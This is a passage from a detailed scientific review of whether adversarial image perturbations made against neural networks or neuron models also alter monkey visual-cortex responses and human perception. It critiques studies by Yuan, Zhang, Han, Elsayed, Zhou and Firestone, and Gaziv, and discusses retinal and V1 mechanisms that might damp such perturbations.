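The likely problem is that a classifier trained only on clean faces has to assign every response to one of the two species. If a damaged picture produces an unfamiliar response that falls on the human side of the boundary, it counts as a success. Yuan and colleagues could not separate such cases from real shifts towards human faces, so they did not compare the methods or estimate a threshold for this direction. They suggest that peculiarities of the neurons or the chosen monkey pictures could be responsible.

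The human participants did not show the same problem. They labelled 77% of the aligned blends as human, compared with 31% of images altered by the most effective untargeted change. This suggests that the problem lies in the neural readout.

The same bias might have affected the human-to-monkey direction. There, an unfamiliar response that falls on the human side counts as a failure, so the low success rates in the table may underestimate how much the neurons' activity changed.

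### Network attacks against neuron-model attacks

The noise-to-face direction is the clearest test of transfer. The neuron-model attack succeeded for 81% of images and the network attack for 0.6%, while the classifiers mistook clean noise for a face 0.4% of the time. The neurons, the readout and the size of the change were the same for both attacks, so the difference in success came from what the search had optimised. Yuan and colleagues also classified the responses in successive 10-millisecond windows and found no consistent sign of an early effect that later disappeared.

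The original 2020 version, *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, contains a more graded measurement. It describes recordings from three monkeys and uses much smaller image changes, with an MSE of at most 100 (ε = 8.8). The researchers measured where each response fell on the line that best separated human from monkey faces, setting the average distance between the two categories to 1. The table shows the results for the monkey whose neurons they had modelled.

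| Altered human faces (MSE 100) | Remaining distance to monkey faces | Classified as monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron-model attack | 0.56 | 32% |
| Attack on one network | 0.98 | 0% |
| Blending | 0.98 | 7% |
| Random noise | 0.94 | 3% |

The network attack moved the responses 2% of the way towards monkey faces, which is less than random noise did. However, the measurement covers only one direction in the space of responses, so the images may have changed individual neurons' responses in ways unrelated to the difference between human and monkey faces.

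The neuron-model attack succeeded for 32% of images at an MSE of 100 in the original version, but for only 19% at an MSE of 800 in the revision. The revised search may have done worse because it suppressed fine detail, which could have removed patterns the neurons were sensitive to. The encoding model may also have been worse. The original version reports a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and recorded responses. The revision reports in one place that the model explained about 40% of the variance and in another that the correlation was 0.4, which would mean it explained only 16%. Because the results varied this much between searches, none of the success rates should be read as a fixed property of the neurons.

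In the original version, Yuan and colleagues trained two other monkeys to sort faces by species on a touchscreen. The monkeys misclassified 5% and 6% of the unaltered images, but chose "monkey" for 56% and 46% of the human faces altered with the neuron model. The revision replaces this test with one that uses only human participants.

### Thresholds for networks, people and neurons

Yuan and colleagues estimated how much images had to change before half of them counted as the target category for each system. The table reports the most effective method in each direction for people and neurons, and the network attack for the networks.

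| Direction | Networks (MSE) | People (MSE) | Monkey neurons (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to monkey | 2.1 | 750 | 1,030 (extrapolated) |
| Monkey to human | 4.3 | 550 | Not interpretable |
| Noise to human face | 5,310 | 70 (extrapolated) | 470 |

In the human-to-monkey direction, the MSE threshold for people is more than 350 times that for networks. The gap is smaller on the ε scale because MSE grows with the square of the length of the change. The networks failed at ε = 1.3 and people at ε = 24, a factor of about 19.

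The comparison also favours people, because the network attack used the networks' own gradients, while the best attack on people used a model of 22 neurons from one monkey. The researchers acknowledge that this probably inflates the ratio. Each threshold is only the smallest change that a particular method found to work, and a better search could lower it.

The networks' estimated threshold of 5,310 in the last row is far too high. It makes them appear far more robust than people when the starting image is noise, but replacing the noise with the most similar face would fool them completely at an MSE of only 1,880. The gradient search failed to find a good image. The networks also had a stricter criterion in this direction, because "human face" had to beat 1,000 other labels.

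Networks, monkey neurons and people also differed in which images fooled them. An image's success at fooling monkey neurons matched its success at fooling people about as closely as the variability in the data allowed. Agreement between networks and primates was usually weaker. When Yuan and colleagues compared the average success of each method instead of each image, three of the six correlations between networks and primates were negative.

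### Encoding models also fail on unfamiliar clean images

An encoding model may predict responses to clean images well but fail on altered ones. Yuan and colleagues checked whether such a failure shows that the brain treats adversarial images in a special way. They fitted the model to human faces, monkey faces, altered faces or combinations of these, then tested it either on new images from the same categories or on a category left out of the fitting data.

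Predictions were much worse for unseen categories. But a model fitted to one clean category did about as badly on another clean category as on altered images, and a model fitted to altered images did about as badly on clean ones. The result held for eight networks, including a vision transformer and two networks with brain-inspired designs, and for four ways of fitting the readout to the transformer.

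Poor predictions for altered faces are therefore not enough to show an adversarial effect, because one would expect poor predictions for any kind of image missing from the fitting data. The losses in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* are consistent with this.

### Comparing patterns in brain scans

The two human studies used functional MRI and compared the results with an artificial network. A voxel has no obvious counterpart among a network's units, so both studies used representational similarity analysis, which compares the relationships between images instead of individual responses to them.

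Write pᵢ for the pattern of activity that image i produces across all voxels in a brain region, or across all units in a network layer. A common measure of the dissimilarity between two images is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(pᵢ, pⱼ)

Two pictures of dogs might have a low dissimilarity value, while a picture of a dog and a picture of a car might have a high one. For 40 images, the values for all 780 pairs form a dissimilarity matrix. The researcher then calculates the rank correlation between two such matrices, which is high if the pairs that are alike in one are also alike in the other. The matrices can come from a brain and a network, or from clean and altered versions of the same pictures.

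### Three people and AlexNet

In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) scanned three people, including the paper's first author. The images came in 40 sets, each with a clean photograph that AlexNet classified correctly, an altered version that it misclassified, and a pattern that looks like meaningless noise to people but that AlexNet assigned to the photograph's category with more than 99% confidence.

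For each type of image, the researchers calculated a dissimilarity matrix in V1, V2, V3, V4 and the lateral occipital cortex, a region that responds strongly to objects. In every region and person, the matrix for clean photographs was more similar to the matrix for altered photographs than to the matrix for noise patterns. The similarity between the clean-photograph and noise-pattern matrices was above chance in only 4 of 15 tests.

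Zhang and colleagues also fitted 120 encoding models, one for each combination of person, region and AlexNet layer, using the responses to clean photographs. Of the 120 models, 113 predicted responses to the altered photographs better than chance, and nine predicted responses to the noise patterns better than chance.

The researchers conclude that activity in the human brain follows what people see. This is reasonable for the noise patterns, since the scans showed little that corresponded to AlexNet's confident labels. The result for the altered photographs is much less informative, because AlexNet passes the same test. Its matrices for clean and altered photographs resembled each other more than expected by chance in every layer, and in layers 1 to 6 the resemblance was stronger than that between clean photographs and noise patterns. Yet AlexNet misclassified all the altered photographs,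 so a similar result in the brain cannot show that the brain was not fooled.

Another problem is how the researchers altered the photographs. They added random noise of up to five grey levels to every pixel value, kept it if AlexNet became more confident in a chosen wrong label, and repeated this until the confidence exceeded 50%. One addition has a length of about ε = 4.5, and k additions together have a length of about 4.5 × √k. Most of the change is therefore ordinary noise, with a weak bias toward the wrong label. The study doesn't report the final size of the change and has no control with unselected noise.

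An earlier preprint, *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2018), reports the same scan results but describes the altered photographs differently. It says the researchers optimised them with gradients until AlexNet's confidence in the wrong label exceeded 99%. The later version says the group used gradient-based images only to check the analysis of AlexNet, because the changes were too faint to see. It calls scanning people with such images "meaningless", as it would amount to showing the same picture twice.

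That reasoning assumes the answer to the question. In the experiment by Guo's group, IT sites responded to changes that people could hardly detect. Researchers could use a scanner to test whether voxels also respond to them.

Having only three participants further weakens the study. Zhang and colleagues defend the sample size with a power analysis that gives an average minimum of 2.9 people. But the analysis takes its effect size from the same three people, and even so the minimum is above three in V3, V4 and the lateral occipital cortex. The main statistical test resampled points on the cortex, not participants, so it does not show that the result holds for other people.

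### Fourteen people and three kinds of noise

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people as they viewed 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. Each picture appeared clean and in three altered versions, two optimised to make the network VGG19 classify them as "gibbon" and one with random Gaussian noise. The participants pressed a button whenever two successive pictures both showed something animate or both showed something inanimate.

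The subjects' answers did not change measurably. Accuracy was 97.5% for clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% for pictures altered by the two attacks, and 99.2% for pictures with Gaussian noise. Reaction times were also similar.

The scans showed small differences. The brain's dissimilarity matrices for one attack, projected gradient descent, correlated significantly with VGG19's matrix for clean pictures in all six brain regions. Those for the other attack correlated significantly in three regions, and those for clean pictures and Gaussian noise in none. Han and colleagues infer that the brain may represent adversarial noise differently from random noise, although people do not notice.

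This pattern is odd because the responses to clean pictures should have matched the network's matrix for clean pictures best. The brain's matrix for clean pictures also had small negative correlations with its matrices for the altered versions, which showed the same faces and objects. If the scans had measured the content of the pictures reliably, those correlations should have been positive.

The experiment's design may explain the result. Each scanning run contained one kind of image, and each kind had two runs of about four minutes, so any difference in head position, attention or tiredness between runs could look like an effect of the noise. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing all three kinds of image within every run. Also, finding a significant correlation in one condition but not in another does not show that the two conditions differ. Showing that requires comparing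 them directly.

The attack's perturbations were clearly visible, and a large part of each was random noise. According to the published settings, projected gradient descent started from a random change of up to 48 grey levels per pixel value, then took at most 20 steps of one level each. The random start has a length of about ε = 42, and the steps can add at most 30.

Representational similarity analysis can also miss the effect that these attacks were most likely to have. Suppose that every altered picture adds the same "gibbon" pattern to the brain's response. Let that pattern have variance w across voxels and be uncorrelated with the pictures' own patterns, which have variance v. Each dissimilarity then becomes

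Dᵢⱼ × v / (v + w)

All the values shrink by the same factor, so their ranks stay the same. Without measurement noise, the clean and altered matrices would match perfectly in rank order even if every picture had moved far towards "gibbon". A classifier trained to separate gibbons from other objects could detect that shift.

The behavioural task had a similar limitation. A gibbon is animate, so a face that looked like one would still call for the same answer. Responses to half of the pictures therefore could not show whether the attack had worked.

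Even if the small differences are real, they may have little to do with adversarial noise. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* reports scans of people looking at objects in two kinds of ordinary random noise. A classifier trained on V1 to V4 responses to clean pictures identified the objects less accurately from responses to noisy ones. The participants still judged whether the objects were animate with at least 95% accuracy in every condition. Ordinary noise can therefore change activity in visual cortex without changing people's judgements.

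### Other recordings

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used EEG, MEG or electrodes in human patients to record responses to images optimised on a classifier. Newer work with functional MRI does not fill the gap. Gifford and colleagues scanned people looking at artificial images, but did not design the images to fool a network. McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2024), in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models*, attacked encoding models of brain scans, and McNeal and Ratan Murty did so again later. Neither study scanned people looking at the resulting images.

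The existing recordings also cover a narrow set of networks. AlexNet dates from 2012 and VGG19 from 2014, and the 14 classifiers in the monkey study were all convolutional networks. None of the three groups tested images that fool a vision transformer or a classifier made robust to adversarial attacks.

### Why single IT sites look more sensitive

The weak effect of network attacks seems to conflict with the recordings by Guo's group, in which every IT site responded to small perturbations. The experiments differ in what the search targeted, how researchers read out the response and how large the image changes were. The sizes in the table are for colour images or their equivalent.

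| Experiment | Target of the search | Readout | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | One IT site | Firing at that site | 1–10 |
| Yuan and colleagues, neuron-model attack | Pattern across 22 neurons | Category from many neurons | 22–43 |
| Yuan and colleagues, network attack | Labels of 14 networks | Category from many neurons | 22–43 |
| Zhang and colleagues | AlexNet's label | Similarity of voxel patterns | Not reported |
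| Han and colleagues, projected gradient descent | VGG19's label | Similarity of voxel patterns | About 42 or more |

The size of the image changes cannot explain the conflict, because the network attacks used larger changes than Guo's group did and had less effect. The attack's target matters a great deal, since success rates for the same neurons were 81% with one target and 0.6% with another. One would expect this if the gradients of standard networks are nearly at right angles to those of the neurons. McNeal and Ratan Murty found a similar relationship among the encoding models they compared, whose gradients were nearly at right angles to one another.

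Results also depend on how responses are read out. A site's firing can change without changing the category, which switches only when the response crosses a boundary. In the original version of the monkey study, the neuron-model attack moved the average response 44% of the way to the other category, yet only 32% of the images counted as successes. A perturbation aimed at a single site might barely affect this measure. The voxels in the two human studies were coarser still, at 8 and 27 cubic millimetres, so each averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whose changes may cancel out.

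A success rate near zero can hide a small but real shift. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* gives some reason to expect one, since it reports that images optimised on a group of networks slightly bias people's choices.

Network attacks may also fail only when they are built on standard networks. In screening tests by Guo's group, perturbations optimised on the units of a robustified network affected IT sites the most. These perturbations targeted internal units rather than a classifier's label, but the result suggests that attacks on robustified classifiers would transfer to visual cortex better than the attacks tested so far.

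## Do such image changes alter what people and animals see?

A recording can show that neurons responded to an image change, but behavioural tests are needed to show whether the change affected what the animal saw. Most behavioural experiments have tested people, and the results seem to conflict. In some experiments, adversarial images have almost no effect on people, while in others a change of 2/255 per pixel value affects their choices. Much of the conflict disappears when detection, bias and misidentification are considered separately.

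### Detection, bias and misidentification

People detect a perturbation if they can tell the altered picture from the clean one. The perturbation biases them if it makes one answer more likely when they have to choose between fixed options. They misidentify the object in the altered picture if they report something else even though the right answer is available.

People can detect random noise without being biased towards any category. They can also be biased without misidentifying anything, as a simple model of choice shows. Suppose each picture produces an internal impression of how cat-like it is, with random noise of standard deviation 1. If the average impressions of two pictures differ by Δ, a person picks the more cat-like one with probability

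P = Φ(Δ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A preference of 56% corresponds to Δ = 0.21. Now suppose the person names the clean object correctly 99% of the time, and the perturbation shifts the impression by the same 0.21 towards the wrong answer. Errors rise only from 1% to 1.7%. If the picture is so hard to see that the person already gets 25% wrong, the same shift raises errors to 32%. Experimenters can therefore make a weak bias look like a much larger effect by making the task harder.

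### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, deliberately made it hard for people to classify pictures. They showed 38 people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then ten flashes of high-contrast random patterns to interrupt further processing of the picture. People then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

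The researchers optimised the perturbations on ten standard networks at once. In front of each network they placed a filter that blurs the edges of the picture as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, which allows at most ε = 56 at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels. The researchers chose this limit to be large enough for people to notice the changes. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it.

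People made more errors with the adversarial images than with the control. A later reanalysis in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. Accuracy was lower with the adversarial images in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person sorting one pair of categories.

People could have made more errors because the perturbation hid an important part of the object. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, with "cat" and "dog" as the options. The perturbation limit was 40/255 (at most ε = 70). People chose the intended category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. This is good evidence that the perturbation biased their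 choices, but it can't show that they misidentified the object, because "aeroplane" wasn't an option.

Elsayed and colleagues write that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled. They base this mainly on readers' inspection of the images, and on an email survey of 13 participants about one picture of a spider. In a later test with no time limit, 50 people still had an error rate of 13.5% on adversarial images of cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% on the control. Long viewing evidently does not remove the effect completely, although some of these errors may have occurred because parts of the animal were hidden.

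### Small biases with unlimited time

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports further experiments by Veerabadran, Elsayed and other researchers, with smaller perturbations. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, with 389 participants, the researchers altered a photograph of an omelette, for example, so that six networks would classify one version as a cat and the other as a truck. Participants chose the picture that looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck.

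The largest allowed change per pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255, or at most ε = 3.5, 7, 14 and 28. At the smallest size, people chose the networks' favoured picture 52% of the time, and a network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The bias grew with the size of the change and averaged about 56% over all four sizes.

A preference of 52% is one extra choice in 50. Telling it apart from guessing with 80% power, the standard used earlier, takes about 4,900 trials, so a small detection test could easily miss an effect of this size. People scored 51% in such a test with the IT-targeted images at ε = 1, which means that they could hardly see the change, but it may still influence their choices very slightly.

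Unlike the other experiments, the omelette experiment kept both pictures the same and changed the question, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture cannot explain the result. Its weakness is that the question was odd. People had to find something cat-like in an omelette, and they may have understood this in different ways.

The evidence supports only a bias. People made few errors when naming the object in a single altered picture, even when the alteration was largest.

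The type of network also mattered. In a comparison at 16/255, people tended to find images made with vision transformers closer to the intended category than images made with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges. The visual cortex recordings described earlier used only attacks on convolutional classifiers, so they may have left out the standard networks whose perturbations transfer best.

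### Guessing what a network would say

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested instead whether people can predict a network's mistakes. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. Five of the experiments used patterns made from scratch rather than altered photographs, so those images have no perturbation size. In the first experiment, people saw 48 such patterns and guessed which of two labels a network had given each one. They were right 74% of the time.

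Zhou and Firestone report that 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance when all 48 labels were available. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out that two matches were enough to count as agreeing, because chance is one match in 48. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded people would also count as agreeing. The average person matched the network on only 10% of the images, and nobody matched it on half of them.

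A person who narrowed 48 labels down to ten plausible ones and guessed would reach 10% agreement. The same person would do very well with only two labels, because a randomly chosen wrong label would usually be implausible. People can therefore score highly in two-way choices without recognising the object.

Dujmović and colleagues tested this by making the wrong labels plausible. For an orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers picked the difficult labels by eye, so 28.5% is not a more natural measure of agreement than 49.8%. But the network was more than 99% confident with all 1,000 of its labels available, and people plainly did not see the images that way.

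Zhou and Firestone doubt that people recognised most of the objects. They distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Their results support the first, which is a form of bias. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with a "cannot tell" button, which lets people decline to answer and so helps to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

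### Changing the reported object

The best evidence of misidentification comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who used robustified networks to study "wormholes" between categories. They showed 119 people one picture at a time, each for 200 milliseconds, with no disruptive pattern afterwards. Participants then chose among nine kinds of animal, including the correct one. The researchers estimated how often each person answered at random and corrected for it.

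At ε = 30, perturbations meant only to disrupt recognition moved about 90% of reports away from the original animal. People who saw nothing and guessed among the nine options would also miss the original animal 89% of the time. A more informative test used perturbations designed to push reports toward a particular wrong animal. People chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real picture of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect.

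The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55%) and on pure noise (70%). Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, at least for the perturbations meant only to disrupt recognition, so the effect does not require very brief glimpses, unlike much of what Elsayed and colleagues measured.

Perturbations from a standard network of the same design barely changed people's reports at sizes up to 30. This is compatible with the subtle biases described above, because naming an object from nine options is a poor way to detect a shift that changes one choice in 50. The bias experiments also used perturbations designed against six networks together, which usually transfer better.

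The smallest image change that alters reports is less certain. The paper gives the best network a score of 9, which appears to be the ε at which the targeted effect first exceeds 10%. But some scores in the same ranking fall outside the range of 0 to 30 the researchers say they searched, so the score may not be a value of ε.

The perturbations at ε = 30 are visible. Spread evenly, they would change each pixel value by about 20 of 255 levels. The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives 30 as the approximate size at which random noise starts to impair recognition. People can see noise much weaker than that, so this threshold does not show when they begin to detect a perturbation.

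With changes of this size, it is debatable whether people are making a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues assumed that an altered cat was still a cat because people with enough time would say so. That test doesn't help when a longer look fails to restore the original answer. Perhaps the altered picture really does contain a dog, and a small change was enough to put it there. The experiment still shows that a change less than a quarter as large as the typical distance between two photographs can replace the object people report.

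The table lists these results alongside those from the detection test by Guo's group. Where the original limit applied to each pixel value, ε is the largest length it allows.

| Experiment | Source of the perturbation | ε | Viewing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Model of IT sites | 1 | 100 ms | Detection close to chance |
| *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* | Six standard networks | 3.5–28 | Unlimited | Bias, with few naming errors |
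| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten standard networks | 56–70 | 63–71 ms | Bias and 4–9 points more errors |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | One standard network | Up to 30 | 200 ms | Almost no change in reports |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | One robustified network | 30 | 200 ms | Misidentification as the intended animal in 60% of reports |

People's reports changed most clearly when the image changes were more than seven times as large as those that overrode a typical IT site's preferred category (ε of about 4). This fits the idea that perception is more stable than the responses of single sites, but the two experiments used different species and targets. Nobody has asked people to name the objects in the images that disturbed the sites.

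### Neurons and choices in the same animal

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recorded both an animal's neurons and its choices on the same neuron-targeted images. The original version of the face experiment by Yuan and colleagues came closest, but it used different monkeys for the neural recordings and the face sorting, so it cannot show whether the images that most disturbed an animal's neurons also fooled that animal.

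Recording IT activity and the monkey's choices at the same time would allow a finer test, because both vary from one presentation to the next, even for the same image. If the monkey reported the wrong object mainly on trials where its IT activity had shifted most, that would suggest the shift contributed to the errors.

*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used electrical stimulation to test whether activity at selected IT sites influences animals' choices. The researchers recorded IT responses to 4,000 computer-generated images, used a model to choose the stimulation sites, and then measured how stimulation shifted the same animals' judgements. The experiment does not show whether a faint image change could produce the activity needed to shift a judgement.

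Training the animals should not be a serious obstacle. In *A battery of image classification challenges*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) taught three monkeys more than ten rules for sorting pictures, such as animals versus objects and humans versus monkeys. After a month of learning how the task worked, the monkeys mastered each rule in a few days and applied it to new pictures. They averaged 760 trials a day in the first task. At that pace, one monkey could complete the 4,900 trials needed to detect a 52% bias in about a week. Detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 15% would take about 140 trials with each kind of image.

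Repetition is a bigger problem, because an animal that sees an altered dog many times may memorise an answer instead of judging what the picture looks like. Recordings often need about 40 presentations of each image, and the monkeys in the sorting experiment gradually learned arbitrary answers for 96 individual pictures. Yuan and colleagues reduced this risk by making altered faces only 5% of the pictures and rewarding responses to them at random. The same precautions would suit a combined experiment but would require many more trials with clean images.

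### A closed loop for behaviour

Nobody appears to have run a closed-loop search for the smallest image change that alters what a person or animal reports. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo designed their images without using any human responses, so they call their results lower bounds. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) comes closest. It adjusts networks to match people's choices, then uses them to make images that shift judgements. However, the search is for images on which people disagree with one another, not for the most disruptive small change to a given photograph.

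A behavioural loop would follow the same steps as one for neurons, but use people's answers instead of recorded responses. Each answer provides little information, at most about three bits with nine options, but thousands of people can take part online. If refitting increased the effect as much as it did for IT sites, the experiment could show that people misidentify objects even when the image changes are well below ε = 30.

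## At which stage of sensory processing could the disturbance be damped?

The eye, the retina and each area of visual cortex could all weaken a perturbation before it affects what an animal sees. In recordings from IT, sites respond to changes of ε = 1 that people can hardly detect, so the earlier stages do not remove such changes completely, at least when the changes are optimised for those sites. The earlier stages may still weaken them a great deal, and averaging across the population could weaken them further.

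Most of the evidence on particular mechanisms comes from artificial networks. If adding a mechanism makes a network robust, that shows the mechanism can work, but it is weak evidence that brains use it, because networks can become robust in very different ways.

### Filtering in the eye and retina

The eye's optics blur the finest patterns, and the retina may smooth the image further. Gap junctions, channels that let current flow directly from one cell to the next, connect neighbouring photoreceptors. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulate this as a grid with one photoreceptor per pixel. The voltage V of cell i follows

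C × dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + g_gap × Σ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

where C is the cell's capacitance, Iᵢ is the current that depends on the light, g_L and E_L describe the leak through the cell's membrane, and the sum runs over the neighbouring cells j. The sum pulls each voltage towards those of its neighbours. In a steady state, the grid weakens a checkerboard of alternating light and dark pixels by a factor of 1 + 8g_gap/g_L compared with a uniform change in brightness. With the stronger of two gap-junction settings in the simulation, this factor is about 30. With the weaker one, it is about 4.

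Yue and colleagues passed greyscale CIFAR-10 images through the grid and trained three standard classifiers on the results. Under a projected gradient descent attack that changed pixel values by up to 0.03 (ε = 1.0 for these small images), the classifiers were right 44% to 68% of the time. When JPEG compression or coarser grey levels replaced the grid, accuracy fell to about 10%.

However, the researchers computed each perturbation on the classifier alone and applied the grid's filter afterwards, so they tested whether perturbations made for the classifier still worked through the grid. When they rewrote the grid as a network that passes gradients and attacked the whole system, the protection disappeared. They conclude that gap junctions probably "mask the true gradient", and suggest that animals benefit from this because the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. This argument is unconvincing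 because an attacker needs only a good model of the path from pixels to neurons, not feedback inside the animal. An encoding model fitted to cortical responses already includes the retina's contribution.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) simulates more of the early pathway, including the relay in the thalamus, with settings taken from physiological studies. It reports that two classifiers were more robust when they received the simulation's output.

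If filtering were the main protection, a network that relied on coarse patterns should be robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks trained to resemble brain scans from seven areas of the human visual pathway. Networks matched to later areas resisted attacks better than those matched to V1. The worst-case perturbations for these more robust networks also had less energy in the finest patterns and more in a middle band, 28 to 56 cycles per image, that people rely on to recognise objects. Energy in this band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness.

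The researchers then trained new networks to rely on a chosen band by scrambling everything outside it in 30% or 50% of the training images. Relying on the middle band made networks less robust, despite the correlation. Relying on coarse patterns helped only modestly, although it changed the networks' use of fine and coarse detail much more than matching networks to the brain had. Filtering therefore probably explains only part of the robustness of brain-like networks. Unlike a learned preference, a fixed filter in the eye physically removes part of the perturbation, but only the finest part. When images are 8 degrees across, as in the IT experiments, the middle band corresponds to 3.5 to 7 cycles per degree, which a primate's eye passes well.

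None of these studies recorded a retina's response to adversarial images. Yue and colleagues call an experiment in a living animal "almost intractable", because it would mean recording activity along the whole visual pathway under very many conditions. Recording only the retina's output is much easier. Goldin's group did so while showing the retina natural images with faint checkerboards added, but the checkerboards were random rather than adversarial.

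### A simulated V1 and the part played by noise

Dapello, Marques and colleagues measured how well 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 clean textures and noise patterns (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, 2020). They also attacked each network with very small perturbations (ε = 0.15 in one version). The networks that predicted V1 better were more robust, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reports that, of the measures of generalisation it examines, only adversarial robustness predicted how accurately a model fits neural responses to naturalistic images.

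To test whether V1-like processing can cause robustness, Dapello and colleagues replaced the first block of several classifiers with a fixed simulation of V1. It processes an image as follows:

1. It applies 512 Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and angle. The researchers drew the filters' properties from measurements of real V1 neurons.
2. Half of the filters act as simple cells, whose negative outputs become zero. The other half act as complex cells, which combine two filters a quarter of a cycle apart and so respond to stripes regardless of their exact position.
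3. It adds random noise to each output, with a variance equal to the output itself, as in Poisson firing.

They then trained the rest of the network on ImageNet in the usual way. The table gives the share of images that versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly. The white-box attacks changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, or had comparable limits in other norms.

| Network | Clean images | White-box attacks | Noise, blur and other corruptions |
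|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Simulated V1 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Simulated V1 without noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |

The simulated V1 defended against these attacks nearly as well as adversarial training did, and it reduced accuracy on clean images much less. This result is more credible than the one for the retinal grid because the attack used gradients through the whole network and averaged ten noisy gradients at every step. With larger perturbations, accuracy fell to zero, as it should when an attack works properly. But the perturbations in the table are only a quarter of the size the ImageNet leaderboard allows.

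Most of the protection depends on the noise. Without it, the simulated V1 is only about 4 points better than the standard network. An average unit produces the equivalent of 0.32 spikes in 25 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.57, so later layers cannot rely on any single unit and have to learn patterns that many units share. When Dapello and colleagues turned the noise off only during the attack, more than half of the improvement remained, which suggests that training with noise had made the later layers more robust. Adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the full benefit, so the V1-like filters matter too.

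These results weaken the case that the original correlation explains robustness. The simulated V1 predicts the recorded neurons about equally well with and without noise, but its robustness differs greatly between the two conditions. A good match to V1 is therefore not enough to make a network robust, and Dapello and colleagues describe the relationship as "far from resolved".

Noise would also be easy to miss as a damping mechanism in a brain. It does not reduce the change in a V1 neuron's average response, so averaging over many presentations would show no damping in V1, even if noise had trained later areas not to respond to the change.

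The V1 recordings in this study cover only clean images. The brain scans by Zhang and colleagues included V1 responses to images that fool AlexNet, but most of the change in those images was ordinary noise. Nobody appears to have published recordings of single V1 neurons responding to images optimised to disturb them under a strict limit on how much the image can change.

### Smooth population responses

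Another possibility is that V1 as a whole responds smoothly, so that a small change to the image can produce only a small change in the population's activity. The main evidence comes from mice. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reports recordings of about 10,000 V1 neurons in mice viewing 2,800 photographs. It splits the activity into principal components, which are patterns across neurons ordered by how much variance each accounts for. The variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n.

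To see why this rate matters, take a population that encodes a single angle θ. Suppose its nth pair of components is n^(−α/2) × cos(nθ) and n^(−α/2) × sin(nθ), so that their variance falls as 1/n^α. A larger α means a faster fall. If θ changes by a tiny amount, each pair changes in proportion to n × n^(−α/2), because the later components vary more rapidly with θ. The squared length of the total change, per unit of θ squared, is

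S = Σ n^(2−α)

This sum stays finite only if α is greater than 3. If α is 4, it never exceeds 1.65, however many components there are. If α is 2, every pair of components adds 1, so the sum is 1,000 for 1,000 pairs and keeps growing. The fine components then dominate the response to a tiny change.

For a stimulus with d dimensions, the nth component varies at a rate of about n^(1/d), and the same argument gives

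α > 1 + 2/d

Photographs vary in many ways, so d is large and the limit is just above 1. The value measured in the mouse recordings is close to this limit. The researchers suggest that the cortex carries about as much detail as it can while keeping its responses smooth.

This does not show that V1 resists adversarial perturbations. The theorem rules out smoothness when the variance falls too slowly, but a fast fall does not guarantee smoothness. If all the neurons switched on together at one boundary, a single component would contain all the variance, but a tiny step across the boundary would change every response. A smooth response can also be very steep. The recordings show how activity varies across different photographs, and nobody measured how it changed when a single photograph was altered slightly.

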